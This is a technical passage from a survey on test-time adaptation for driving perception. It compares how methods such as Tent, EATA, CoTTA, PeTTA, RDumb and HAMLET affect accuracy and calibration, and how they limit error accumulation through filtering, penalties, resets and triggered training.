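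Stronger assumptions about the data can remove the growth in error. A classifier that starts close to the best boundary recovers the best boundary at every stage if each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, the clouds stay well apart and move slowly, and unlabelled data are unlimited. The result also assumes that training finds the best solution near the current weights, which ordinary gradient descent may not do.

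Kumar and colleagues also tested the approach on two image datasets. One contained handwritten digits rotated gradually from near 0 to 60 degrees, and the other consisted of American school portraits from 1905 to 1973, in which the model had to classify gender. The scores are accuracy on the final stage (%):

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the final stage only | 33.0 | 76.9 |
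| Self-training on all stages mixed together | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Self-training stage by stage | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The source model was wrong about most of the fully rotated digits, so training directly on them barely helped. Training on the intermediate angles first kept most labels correct at each stage. In another set of runs, removing dropout and batch normalisation, which regularise the model, lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 45.8%. Replacing hard labels with the model's probabilities lowered it to 44.1%.

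Hard labels were thus essential for learning in this test, but they also cause the overconfidence in the ten-pixel example. Kumar and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the more accurate classifier may have been badly calibrated.

The kind of gradual change also mattered. In a further test, each digit was either nearly upright or rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, with no angles in between, and the share of rotated digits slowly increased. Stage-by-stage training then reached only 33.5%, about the same as training on the final stage alone. Fog that thickens over ten minutes resembles the earlier, successful test. A drive that alternates between clear road and dense fog banks is closer to the unsuccessful one, even if the fog banks become steadily more frequent.

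In the SHIFT driving experiments, gradual adaptation helped in rain but did harm in fog. Fog can hide distant objects completely, so at some point there may be no boundary that separates their classes well, however slowly the fog arrives. The theory also assumes that class shares stay constant, but they can change within minutes when a car leaves a motorway for a town centre.

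## What adaptation does to calibration

Minimising entropy or training on pseudo-labels raises confidence whether or not the predictions are right, so calibration should get worse as a model adapts. Measurements mostly support this. The main exception is that recomputing the normalisation statistics can greatly improve calibration before any training. The evidence comes from image classification, apart from one study of object detectors on driving images.

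### Accuracy and ECE over fifteen corruptions

Tan and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. They tested a 50-layer ResNet, which uses batch normalisation, and a vision transformer (ViT), whose layer normalisation computes its statistics within each image. Each model worked through 15 types of corruption, with 50,000 images of each type in batches of 64. These are means over the 15 types (%):

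| Method | Return to source weights | ResNet accuracy | ResNet ECE | ViT accuracy | ViT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | no updates | 17.9 | 12.6 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| New statistics only | no updates to weights | 33.7 | 2.7 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Tent | after each corruption | 43.1 | 8.5 | 53.9 | 8.8 |
| SAR | never | 44.0 | 10.3 | 58.2 | 9.3 |
| EATA | never | 48.4 | 14.3 | 62.6 | 14.6 |
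| CoTTA | never | 38.8 | 29.3 | 50.5 | 27.6 |
| MEMO | after each image | 23.1 | 19.5 | 45.6 | 35.6 |

SAR and EATA minimise entropy like Tent but skip unreliable predictions. MEMO makes 64 altered copies of a single image and lowers the entropy of the average prediction across them.

On the ResNet, recomputing the batch statistics nearly doubled the accuracy and removed almost four fifths of the calibration error. Tent's entropy steps then raised accuracy by another 9.4 points but also raised ECE by 5.7 points. Tent is still better calibrated than the source model in this table because of the new statistics. The ViT has no batch statistics to recompute, so Tent changes it only through training, and Tent's ECE there is higher than the source model's.

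Tent had a higher ECE than new statistics alone for 11 of the 15 corruptions, with the largest gap for reduced contrast (21.9% against 7.6%). For fog, its ECE was lower (3.4% against 5.4%) and its accuracy was seven points higher. If the model with new statistics was underconfident in fog, sharper predictions would have brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

### What the missing resets cost

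The table treats the methods unequally. Tent started afresh for each corruption because it collapses on this benchmark without resets, while SAR, EATA and CoTTA carried their weights from one corruption to the next. In their supplement, Tan and colleagues reset those three as well (%):

| Network and method | Accuracy: resets | No resets | ECE: resets | No resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SAR | 44.4 | 44.0 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
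| ResNet, EATA | 48.4 | 48.4 | 8.1 | 14.3 |
| ResNet, CoTTA | 38.0 | 38.8 | 5.0 | 29.3 |
| ViT, SAR | 55.5 | 58.2 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| ViT, EATA | 61.8 | 62.6 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| ViT, CoTTA | 54.5 | 50.5 | 8.4 | 27.6 |

When the four methods are treated equally, Tent has the highest ECE on both networks, though only by a few tenths of a point. So the first table doesn't support the claim that CoTTA is inherently worse calibrated than Tent. It does show that running for a long time without a reset worsens calibration, and that accuracy is a poor guide to how much. EATA's accuracy on the ResNet was the same under both protocols, but its ECE rose from 8.1% to 14.3% without resets. On the ViT, SAR and EATA became more accurate without resets but worse calibrated.

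CoTTA's results on the ResNet show how quickly this can happen. Gaussian noise came first, so both protocols gave the same result, 19.9% accuracy and an ECE of 3.6%. On shot noise, the second corruption, carrying over the adapted weights raised accuracy from 20.8% to 31.8% but also raised ECE from 4.5% to 17.4%. By the last corruption, JPEG compression, the version without resets had both lower accuracy (43.1%, compared with 47.2% with resets) and higher ECE (35.9%, compared with 1.4%). A camera recording ten frames a second would produce the 50,000 images of one corruption in about 83 minutes.

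The brightness column is the most worrying. Brightening was the mildest corruption in the set, and the source ResNet handled it fairly well, with 58.7% accuracy and an ECE of 2.3%. After adapting to ten other corruptions, CoTTA had 51.8% accuracy on brightening and an ECE of 33.1%. When it started from the source weights instead, it had 66.9% accuracy and an ECE of 3.8%. A car that had adapted through hours of bad weather might likewise be less accurate and far worse calibrated in easy conditions than one that had never adapted.

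Resets don't guarantee good calibration, though, because a single update on one image can produce a large calibration error. MEMO restores the source model after every image, so errors can't accumulate, but it still had the highest ECE of all the methods on the ViT.

The two networks also differed on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 artistic renditions of ImageNet objects such as drawings and sculptures. With a single dataset, there is no difference between the protocols (%):

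| Method | ResNet accuracy | ResNet ECE | ViT accuracy | ViT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.0 | 17.7 | 52.5 | 5.0 |
| New statistics only | 40.4 | 13.4 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Tent | 42.3 | 17.8 | 54.2 | 7.4 |
| SAR | 42.7 | 14.6 | 55.0 | 5.2 |
| EATA | 44.9 | 16.7 | 58.2 | 5.8 |
| CoTTA | 42.4 | 15.8 | 56.4 | 7.4 |
| MEMO | 41.9 | 26.9 | 57.5 | 32.1 |

All the methods raised accuracy on both networks. On the ViT, they all raised ECE too. On the ResNet, SAR, EATA and CoTTA lowered ECE, but none lowered it as much as new statistics alone. Adaptation can improve calibration when a network starts out badly calibrated for reasons that new statistics can fix, but a network that starts out well calibrated has little room to improve and can get worse.

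### Whether the error is overconfidence

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Tan and colleagues call the errors severe overconfidence, but they don't publish reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence and would show which it was.

Some of the reported accuracy and ECE figures are enough to show overconfidence. In an underconfident bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence can't be larger than the accuracy, so underconfidence across all bins can't contribute more to ECE than the model's overall accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, the source ResNet had an accuracy of 1.8% and an ECE of 16.6%, so at least 14.8 points of its ECE came from overconfidence. MEMO on the ViT with glass blur had an accuracy of 28.5% and an ECE of 45.7%, so at least 17.2 points came from overconfidence.

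CoTTA's results are harder to interpret, but overconfidence is the likelier explanation. With reduced contrast, accuracy and ECE were both 36.0%. That would mean an average confidence of 72% if the model were overconfident throughout, which is much more plausible for a working classifier than the roughly zero confidence that pure underconfidence would require. On the brightened images, accuracy was 51.8% and ECE was 33.1%, so average confidence would be 84.9% if the model were overconfident throughout or 18.7% if it were underconfident throughout. The lower figure is possible because CoTTA can train on predictions averaged over altered copies of an image, and averaging tends to flatten the probabilities. I would not rule out a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence.

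### Rising error while the noise stays the same

Calibration averaged over many corruptions reflects changes in both the images and the model. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* separates these effects with two experiments on image classification.

The first keeps the model fixed while the images pass through 15 types of corruption. ECE still rose and fell as the corruption changed. The first 1,000 images and the last 1,000 both had an ECE of about 20%, but their reliability diagrams looked markedly different. A score threshold chosen on the first group could therefore behave quite differently on the last.

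The second experiment keeps the corruption fixed and lets the model adapt. Tent ran on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, and the final model's calibration error was three times the initial model's. This time the researchers drew reliability diagrams, and they attribute the increase to overconfidence. The error, measured over a sliding window of recent images, rose steadily throughout the run. Since the noise never changed, the updates must have caused the increase. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 images per corruption, which is as many frames as a car's camera would record in under 17 minutes at ten frames a second.

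Tan and colleagues ran a similar test with the ViT and Gaussian noise, using 80% of the images for adaptation and the other 20% for evaluation. They tested the current model every 75 batches, so each score comes from a single version of the model. After Tent's accuracy levelled off, both accuracy and calibration deteriorated rapidly. Stopping the updates at the right moment would have avoided this, but identifying that moment required labels.

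*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* also reports a less obvious result, from Tent on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. The researchers computed ECE separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and found that both values rose with the severity of the corruption. Among correct predictions, accuracy is 1 in every bin, so the formula reduces to

ECE (correct predictions) = 1 − mean confidence

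Among incorrect predictions, accuracy is 0, and it reduces to

ECE (incorrect predictions) = mean confidence

Heavier corruption thus made the adapted model less confident in its correct predictions and more confident in its wrong ones. This is worse than a uniform rise in confidence, after which the wrong predictions can still have the lowest scores and a stricter threshold can still filter them out. When the scores of correct and wrong predictions move closer together, every threshold discards more correct predictions for each error it catches. The pseudo-label filters used during adaptation become less effective for the same reason.

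The absolute ECE values in that study aren't comparable with those from ImageNet-C because the study computes ECE for each batch and averages the results, and small batches inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gave all 64 images in a batch a confidence of 0.8, the share of correct predictions would still differ from 0.8 by about four percentage points on average, by chance.

### SHOT and AdaContrast

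If entropy minimisation harms calibration, a method that avoids it should do better. *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches on VisDA-C, a benchmark for adapting from rendered objects to real photographs. Several of its 12 classes (car, bus, truck, bicycle, person) also occur in driving.

The older method, SHOT, combines entropy minimisation with pseudo-labels that it updates once per pass through the target data. Their own method, AdaContrast, updates its pseudo-labels with every batch and lets similar images vote on them. It compares the features of an image with those of stored target images, finds the N nearest and averages their class probabilities:

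p̂ = (1/N) Σ_j p_j

The class with the highest average probability becomes the pseudo-label. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a truck a probability of 0.8 for bus, but confidently classifies 8 of its 11 nearest neighbours as trucks. The average then favours truck, so the image gets the right label even though the model's own prediction for it was wrong. The model is then trained to predict this label on a heavily altered copy of the image.

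AdaContrast also trains with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of two altered copies of an image and pushes them away from those of other images. The loss does not push apart images with the same pseudo-label, so members of a class can stay close together. Another term favours predictions spread over many classes.

Both methods adapted offline (%):

| Measure | SHOT | AdaContrast |
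|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 78.3 | 84.5 |
| ECE | 2.97 | 0.65 |
| Largest gap in any bin | 39.16 | 8.20 |

The reliability diagram showed that SHOT was overconfident, with accuracy below its confidence. AdaContrast's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. Chen and colleagues credit this to avoiding entropy minimisation, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate that effect. AdaContrast still trains on hard labels, which also push confidence upwards. Its labels are right more often than SHOT's, and that alone would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

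SHOT's figures are also odd. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so with 78.3% accuracy and an ECE of 2.97%, SHOT's mean confidence can't have exceeded about 81.3%. That is low for a method that trains a model to be certain. The same ECE means that the bin with the 39-point gap can't have held more than 7.6% of the predictions. Label smoothing may explain part of this, since the source model was trained on targets of about 0.9 instead of 1, which keeps confidence down. Even so, such a small ECE is hard to reconcile with a reliability diagram in which the bars fall well below the diagonal. The direction of the result is credible, but the exact values deserve some caution.

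The comparison also leaves out the source model's ECE, so it ranks the two adapted models without showing whether adaptation improved the calibration of either.

### A driving detector whose calibration improved

In *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Munir, Khan and colleagues (2021) found that the ECE of a camera detector fell during self-training. The study uses driving images, but it adapts the detector offline with labelled source data, so its setting is very different from that of Tent or CoTTA.

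Their starting point is that a detector's confidence is unreliable after a shift, so choosing pseudo-labels by confidence lets in too many errors. They use Monte Carlo dropout instead. The detector processes each image ten times, each time with a random 10% of its features switched off, and the boxes pass through these steps:

1. Boxes from different passes count as the same object if they have the same class and an intersection over union above 0.5.
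2. The method averages the confidence of the matching boxes.
3. A box becomes a pseudo-label if the average is at least 0.5 and the object appears in at least half of the passes.
4. Every other box marks an uncertain region. The method crops a larger area around it, five times the size of the box, and uses the crop for feature alignment with a domain classifier, as in STAL3D.

Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in nine of the ten passes, with an average confidence of 0.70, and mistakes a patch of fog for a car in three, with an average confidence of 0.95. A confidence threshold of 0.8 alone would keep the fog and discard the pedestrian, while the dropout rule would do the opposite. The dropout rule can't filter out a pole that the detector mistakes for a pedestrian in every pass, because that error doesn't depend on a few features.

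The first round uses only feature alignment, since the early pseudo-labels are poor. Two rounds with both parts follow. The tests covered three transfers, two of them for cars only. The scores are average precision at an overlap of 0.5 (%), and "supervised" means training on labelled target images:

| Transfer | Source model | After the first round | After all three | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
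| Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes, eight classes | 20.4 | 27.4 | 39.6 | 41.5 |
| Sim10k to Cityscapes, cars | 38.0 | 46.3 | 51.8 | 69.7 |
| KITTI to Cityscapes, cars | 34.9 | 38.5 | 45.6 | 69.7 |

Sim10k consists of synthetic images, and Foggy Cityscapes adds computed fog to the real Cityscapes images.

Munir and colleagues plotted ECE over the course of adaptation instead of tabulating it, and computed it from the boxes' positions as well as their scores. ECE fell with dropout-selected pseudo-labels alone, fell further with alignment on the uncertain regions alone, and was lowest with both. In a second plot, which covered only the pseudo-labels, ECE was lower when the selected boxes were more certain.

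Choosing pseudo-labels by dropout also improved precision. On Sim10k to Cityscapes, it raised the source model's precision from 38.0% to 49.5%, while choosing them by confidence raised it to only 43.2%. At a stricter overlap threshold of 0.75, dropout reached 26.9% and confidence 19.8%, so dropout also gave better-fitting boxes.

Several differences could explain why calibration improved here but got worse in classification. Labelled source images stay in the training throughout, and their loss penalises confident mistakes, which no pseudo-label does. The pseudo-labels have passed a test other than the detector's own confidence. The classification loss on target images also covers only the places with a pseudo-label, so an object that the selection missed isn't treated as background, whereas in ST3D it is. The ECE curves compare dropout selection, alignment and their combination, but not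 ordinary confidence-based selection, so they can't show how much the dropout test contributed.

A low ECE among the selected boxes is a good sign for the next round of training, which learns from those boxes. But it is weak evidence about the vehicle's other decisions, because the measurement excludes uncertain boxes and objects that the detector never found. On small objects (under 32 pixels), which include distant cars and pedestrians, the full method reached an average precision of only 6.4%, compared with 4.6% for the source model.

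### Overconfidence without collapse

An adapted model can become badly calibrated while staying accurate, or it can collapse and stop predicting some classes. Both happened in the ImageNet-C experiments without resets. EATA kept its accuracy but its ECE rose, and Tent's accuracy fell to almost 0% on both clean and corrupted images after the first three corruptions.

Chen and colleagues made a reduced version of AdaContrast collapse by raising its learning rate tenfold. This version had the neighbour vote but neither the contrastive loss nor the other safeguards. Its average accuracy over the 12 classes was 86.5% at the normal rate and 9.9% at the higher rate, close to the 8.3% of random guessing. The collapse did not show in the training loss, because the model was fitting its wrong pseudo-labels well.

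With 12 or 1,000 balanced classes, anyone with labels would notice such a failure immediately. Road scenes can hide it. Take 1,000 pixels, of which 900 are road and 100 are pedestrian, and two adapted models that give every prediction a confidence of 0.98:

| Measure | Overconfident model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Road pixels labelled correctly | 850 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Pedestrian pixels labelled correctly | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
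| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Intersection over union for pedestrians | 0.33 | 0 |

Accuracy and ECE are identical, yet the collapsed model no longer sees pedestrians. Only the score for the pedestrian class separates the two.

The distinction also determines which remedies can work. Both models are right 90% of the time, so lowering all their scores to 0.90 would reduce the ECE of either one to zero. But this would not change any predicted class, so the collapsed model would still miss every pedestrian.

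### What is missing for driving

Tan and colleagues measured ECE on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, but they report only mIoU on the ACDC driving images. The studies of online lidar perception and end-to-end driving described earlier also do not report calibration error for the adapted models. CoTTA's scores stayed steady over ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow, but they do not measure how its confidence changed.

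The classification results give some reason for concern. On ImageNet-C, CoTTA's accuracy held up reasonably well from the second corruption to the last, but its ECE doubled. That run took about 11,700 updates, compared with 16,000 for ten rounds of ACDC. However, the learning rates, losses per update and numbers of classes differ, and a segmentation model averages its loss over many pixels. An ECE of 29% on photographs of single objects therefore does not predict the ECE on street scenes.

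The type of network probably matters in driving as it did in classification. Like the ViT, SegFormer (the usual network on ACDC) has little to gain from new statistics, so any change in its calibration would come mainly from training. DeepLabV3+ is closer to the ResNet, and new statistics greatly improved its accuracy in artificial snow. On ImageNet-C, new statistics lowered the ResNet's ECE in snow from 25.3% to 1.1%, and Tent brought it back up to 6.5%. DeepLabV3+ may well show a similar pattern, but no one has measured it yet.

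Adaptation could even improve calibration if the source model's calibration is poor enough to begin with. On the simulated SHIFT images, the source model's ECE in fog and at night was high enough to leave a lot of room for improvement. The detector study found such an improvement, but under much more favourable conditions than a car would have when adapting on its own.

Researchers could fill this gap without new annotation, because ACDC already has labels for every image in the test and the networks already produce a probability for every pixel. They could compute a signed calibration error for each predicted class after every round of the same ten-round runs and report it alongside the mIoU they publish now.

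## Limiting error accumulation

Engineers can slow error accumulation by restricting which predictions a model learns from, how far its weights move, how long it runs before a reset, or when it trains. The model still labels its own data under all these limits, but later frames, other detectors, other vehicles and human annotators can supply labels that contradict its own. The evidence on filtering predictions and limiting weight changes comes from image classification, the evidence on resets comes from both image classification and driving images, and the rest comes from driving data. Almost all the studies measure accuracy rather than calibration.

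### Choosing which predictions to learn from

EATA minimises entropy as Tent does, but gives each prediction y a weight:

loss = w(y) · H(y)

w(y) = exp(H₀ − H(y)) if H(y) < H₀ and cos(y, ȳ) < ε, and 0 otherwise

Here H(y) is the entropy of the prediction y, and ȳ is the average of earlier predictions. cos(y, ȳ) is 1 when the two sets of class probabilities are identical and 0 when no class has a nonzero probability in both. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, H₀ is 0.4 × ln 1,000, or about 2.76, and ε is 0.05.

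The entropy threshold H₀ removes high-entropy predictions, and the exponential gives the most weight to the remaining predictions with the lowest entropy. A prediction with an entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of 9.6, and one with an entropy of 2.5 gets 1.3. The same rule gives a threshold of 1.18 for a driving model with 19 classes. The foggy pixel from the earlier examples, which the model labels "pole" with a probability of 0.6, has an entropy of 0.90, so it passes the threshold whether or not the label is correct.

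The redundancy filter keeps a prediction y only if cos(y, ȳ) < ε, where ȳ is the running average of the model's predictions. After a long run of buses, for example, it skips another bus. The right value of ε depends on the number of classes. If ȳ is spread evenly over K classes, the cosine is at least 1/√K, which is 0.03 for 1,000 classes and 0.23 for 19. A threshold of 0.05 would then exclude every prediction of a 19-class driving model.

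Class imbalance in street scenes changes which pixels the filter keeps. If the average prediction is 60% road, 25% building, 14% sky and 1% pedestrian, fully confident predictions of those classes have cosine similarities to it of 0.90, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.02. With ε at 0.05, the filter would keep only the pixels predicted as pedestrian. This would stop road from dominating the updates, but it would also give a pole mislabelled as a pedestrian far more influence.

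SAR uses the same kind of entropy threshold and then changes the update. Its designers found that some images with very large gradients still pass the threshold and can push the model towards collapse. SAR therefore looks for weights at which the entropy stays low even after a small disturbance:

1. It computes the entropy gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. It moves temporarily to θ + ρ g/‖g‖, a short step in the direction that raises the entropy fastest.
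3. It computes the gradient again there, returns to θ and takes its ordinary step with this second gradient.

SAR steers the model toward weights where entropy stays low when the weights change slightly, because a single bad gradient does less damage there. If two settings of the weights both have an average entropy of 0.30, and a small change raises it to 0.32 at one and 0.90 at the other, SAR favors the first. Each update takes two forward and backward passes instead of one.

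A stable setting can still be a bad one. If a model labels everything "road" with near-certainty, its entropy is close to zero and barely changes under a small disturbance. SAR therefore also tracks a running average of the entropy and restores the source model when that average falls below 0.2. A healthy model might also reach that value on an empty motorway in clear weather.

### Limiting how far the weights move

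EATA's other safeguard is a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the source model:

penalty = β Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

where θ_i⁰ is the source value of parameter i, β sets the overall strength and F_i measures the parameter's importance. Before deployment, engineers run Q unlabelled images from the original conditions through the source model, treat its predictions as labels and average the squared gradients:

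F_i = (1/Q) Σ_q (∂loss(x_q)/∂θ_i)²

This average is an estimate of the Fisher information. If two parameters have importances of 4 and 0.01 and both move by 0.1, they add 0.04 and 0.0001 to the sum. The model can therefore adapt mainly through parameters that had little effect on its predictions for the original images. A parameter that matters only for pedestrians at night may have a low importance because it hardly affected predictions for the daylight images, and it can then drift almost freely.

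On the medium version of CCC, a benchmark of gradually changing corruptions, Press and colleagues report 35.4% accuracy for EATA and 1.1% for ETA, the same method without the penalty. On a shorter stream, where ETA didn't collapse, the penalty slowed learning and lowered accuracy by two points.

EATA's protection failed with a vision transformer. Its accuracy was 38.5% on medium CCC, compared with 42.0% for the source model, and 8.6% on hard CCC, compared with 22.0%. Strengthening the penalty did not stabilise it. EATA also failed when Hoang and colleagues repeated ImageNet-C 20 times with images of the same class arriving together. Its error rose from 60.4% on the first pass to 99.0% on the last.

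PeTTA, from the same study, adjusts its limits to the measured drift. It builds on a teacher-student method and keeps a running mean feature vector μ_c for the images that the model assigns to each class c. It compares this with the mean μ_c⁰ and covariance Σ_c⁰ of the class in the source data:

γ_c = 1 − exp(−(μ_c − μ_c⁰)ᵀ (Σ_c⁰)⁻¹ (μ_c − μ_c⁰))

The result is 0 when the means agree and approaches 1 as they separate. PeTTA averages γ_c over the classes predicted in the current batch and uses the average γ to set two quantities:

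penalty weight = γ λ₀

teacher step = (1 − γ) η₀

Here λ₀ is the full strength of a penalty on the distance from the source weights, and η₀, normally 0.001, is how far the teacher moves towards the student at each update. As γ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalty rises from 10% to 90% of its full strength, and the teacher's speed falls from 90% to 10% of normal.

PeTTA also adds an anchor loss, which pulls the student's class probabilities towards those of the frozen source model:

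anchor loss = − Σ_c p_c(source) log p_c(student)

Hoang and colleagues tested the parts separately. The table gives the mean error over 20 passes (%), with source-model errors of 43.5% and 82.0%:

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or anchor loss | 42.6 | 93.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 42.0 | 92.9 |
| Anchor loss only | 25.4 | 68.1 |
| Drift-dependent penalty and teacher step | 23.9 | 75.7 |
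| Full PeTTA | 22.8 | 60.5 |

A fixed penalty barely helped. On ImageNet-C, the anchor loss produced most of the improvement, so comparing predictions with the source model's was more useful there than measuring drift. The full method's error stayed nearly constant, at 59.1% on the fourth pass and 60.2% on the twentieth.

PeTTA's drift measure, γ, can be misleading. Fog changes an image's features even if the model's weights are the same, so γ can rise because of the weather alone, and PeTTA would then slow its adaptation when the model most needs it. γ also adds up shifts across features, so a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 100 features is enough to give γ = 0.63. And if the model stops predicting pedestrians, that class drops out of the average, so γ no longer reflects its drift.

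The anchor loss penalises every departure from the source model, including corrections. If the source model labels a snow-covered road "sidewalk", the loss keeps pulling the student back to that label. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation can't guarantee that errors will stop accumulating. PeTTA also needs feature statistics from the source data and a small, class-balanced memory of recent images.

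### Returning to the source model

RDumb is ETA with one addition: it restores the source weights after every 1,000 updates. Press and colleagues compared it with more elaborate methods on the long CCC runs and the shorter stream described earlier (mean accuracy of a 50-layer network, %):

| Method | Shorter stream | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
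| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA fell below the source model on every version of CCC, although it restores a few random weights at each step. RDumb's lead over EATA on the easy and hard versions was small, about the size of the variation between runs. The lead was much larger with the vision transformer on medium CCC, where RDumb reached 50.2% and EATA fell below the source model. A reset doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. With a Swin transformer on hard CCC, RDumb scored 8.0% and the source model 9.3%.

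A reset discards everything the model has learned, including both the accumulated errors and the useful adjustment to the current weather. RDumb loses little from this because ETA relearns within about 200 updates. Press and colleagues chose the reset interval using four corruptions that the main tests didn't use. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, peaked at 46.7% with one every 1,000, and was still 46.4% with one every 2,000, so resetting too often reduced accuracy more than waiting somewhat too long.

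Choosing the reset interval required labels, and the interval doesn't translate directly to a car. At ten frames a second, 1,000 updates on batches of 64 images take about 107 minutes, but a car that updates on every frame makes 1,000 updates in 100 seconds. A fixed schedule can also restore the daylight model in a dark tunnel, which would abruptly change the scores that tracking and planning receive.

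The reset interval matters when comparing RDumb with PeTTA. In Hoang and colleagues' test on CCC, the average error was 64% for PeTTA, 75% for RDumb and 83% for the source model. They describe RDumb as resetting every 1,000 images, which is only about 16 updates. In the original RDumb experiments on medium CCC, RDumb's error was 61%, while the source model's was also about 83%. PeTTA's apparent lead could come largely from resetting RDumb too often, although the runs may have differed in other ways.

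A reset can instead depend on the model's behavior. Volpi, De Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *On the Road to Online Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation*, introduced the OASIS benchmark, which tests such resets on driving images. They train the source model on video game frames, choose all settings on simulated drives with changing weather and cities, and then run each method once on real images, so that no one can tune a method on the conditions it will face.

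Their trigger compares the number of classes that the source model and the adapted model find in the last K frames:

ψ = Σ (classes found by source model) − Σ (classes found by adapted model)

When ψ exceeds a threshold, the system restores the source model. If the source model finds 12 classes per frame and the adapted one finds 10, ψ reaches 40 after 20 frames. Volpi and colleagues also tested an oracle, which uses the true labels to reset whenever the adapted model does worse than the source model.

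The table gives the percentage change in mIoU relative to the source model, so a gain of 8.2% on ACDC is about 2.8 points. "City" is Cityscapes, with artificial fog and rain or in its original form:

| Strategy | Pseudo-labels: ACDC | City, weather | City, original | Entropy: ACDC | City, weather | City, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after every frame | +2.9 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +4.9 | +3.1 | −1.2 |
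| No reset | −11.7 | −9.4 | −17.4 | +2.7 | +6.4 | −0.9 |
| No reset, with labelled source images | +2.8 | +3.9 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 | +0.2 |
| Reset when classes disappear | +8.2 | +9.0 | 0.0 | +7.3 | +9.1 | +0.9 |
| Oracle reset | +11.6 | +12.7 | +2.9 | +10.9 | +12.2 | +1.9 |

Without resets, pseudo-label training made the model worse on all three datasets. In one ACDC sequence, the model stopped recognising sidewalks, pedestrians and poles. Using the class-count trigger to decide when to reset turned the losses in bad weather into gains. It also did better than resetting after every frame, because the model could keep what it learned between resets. On the original Cityscapes images, it gained almost nothing. Continually updating only the normalisation statistics also raised mIoU on ACDC by 6.8%, so the trigger had only a small advantage over the simplest method.

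Better timing could improve results by as much as the gap to the oracle. The class-count trigger detects missing classes, not overconfidence, and it assumes that the classes the source model predicts are really there. ψ therefore rises when the source model wrongly predicts a train in the dark and the adapted model correctly removes it, but doesn't change when both models miss a pedestrian. The trigger also requires running the source model on every frame alongside the adapted one.

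### Training only when conditions change

Continuing to train a model during an hour of steady rain uses computation and gives errors more chances to accumulate. HAMLET, by Botet Colomer, Dovesi and colleagues (2023), trains a segmentation model only after it detects a change in conditions.

A drop in the source model's confidence would be an obvious signal. Botet Colomer and colleagues reject it because the source model's calibration deteriorates far from its training conditions, exactly where the signal matters most. HAMLET instead attaches a small prediction layer to the early part of a frozen source network and measures how well it agrees with the adapting student:

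D = − Σ log g(student's class)

where g is the probability that the small layer gives to the class the student predicts, and the sum runs over pixels. The frozen layer copes badly with unfamiliar weather, so D rises as the rain gets heavier. HAMLET averages D over groups of frames and compares each average with a stored level. When the difference exceeds a threshold z, it stores the new level and starts training for

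L = K · |change in level| / z

updates. A change of 2z gets twice as many updates as one of z. Slow changes also trigger training eventually, because HAMLET keeps the old level until the total change is large enough.

The network trains on a teacher's pseudo-labels mixed with labelled source images from a small store. A separate controller decides how many of the network's four modules to update, favouring those that reduce the loss most for the time they take. This cut backward-pass computation by 34%.

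The main test adds artificial rain to Cityscapes images, increasing it in steps to 200 millimetres and then reducing it again. The models run on a consumer graphics card. The mean below is the harmonic mean over six rain levels as the storm builds (mIoU, %). Botet Colomer and colleagues print 57.8% for the small source model, which matches an ordinary average, so the table gives the harmonic mean calculated from its six scores:

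| Method | Mean as rain increases | Heaviest rain | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small source model | 53.4 | 31.2 | 48.4 |
| Large source model | 64.7 | 46.7 | 11.5 |
| Tent | 56.2 | 35.9 | 10.0 |
| CoTTA | 65.6 | 57.2 | 0.6 |
| CoTTA, training every 50th frame | 59.2 | 39.7 | 27.0 |
| HAMLET | 66.8 | 59.2 | 29.1 |

All the adapting methods use the small network. HAMLET was slightly more accurate than full CoTTA and almost 50 times faster, but the comparison favours HAMLET because it could rehearse labelled source images and CoTTA could not. Training CoTTA less often made it fast enough, but it lost most of its advantage in the heaviest rain, so when to update matters as well as how often. The large unadapted network was also more accurate and faster than Tent, so an engineer with spare computing power might do better to use a stronger source model.

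Skipping updates lowered HAMLET's accuracy. Averaged over the whole storm, it scored 66.9% at 29.7 frames per second, while a version that trained on every frame scored 69.5% at 5.9. In a faster storm, with changes three times as frequent, HAMLET trained so often that it slowed to 9.1 frames per second. After the main storm, it scored 71.0% in clear weather, compared with 73.4% before adapting.

The detector doesn't distinguish a change in the weather from a fault in the student. If the student begins to label pedestrians as road, its agreement with the frozen layer falls and D rises, just as in heavier rain. HAMLET would respond with more training. The labelled source images should limit the damage, but a reset might be safer. Poor calibration in the frozen layer can also distort D, because D contains that layer's own probability. Botet Colomer and colleagues say that measuring disagreement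 between predictions avoids the problem of miscalibration, but it only avoids relying on the student's confidence.

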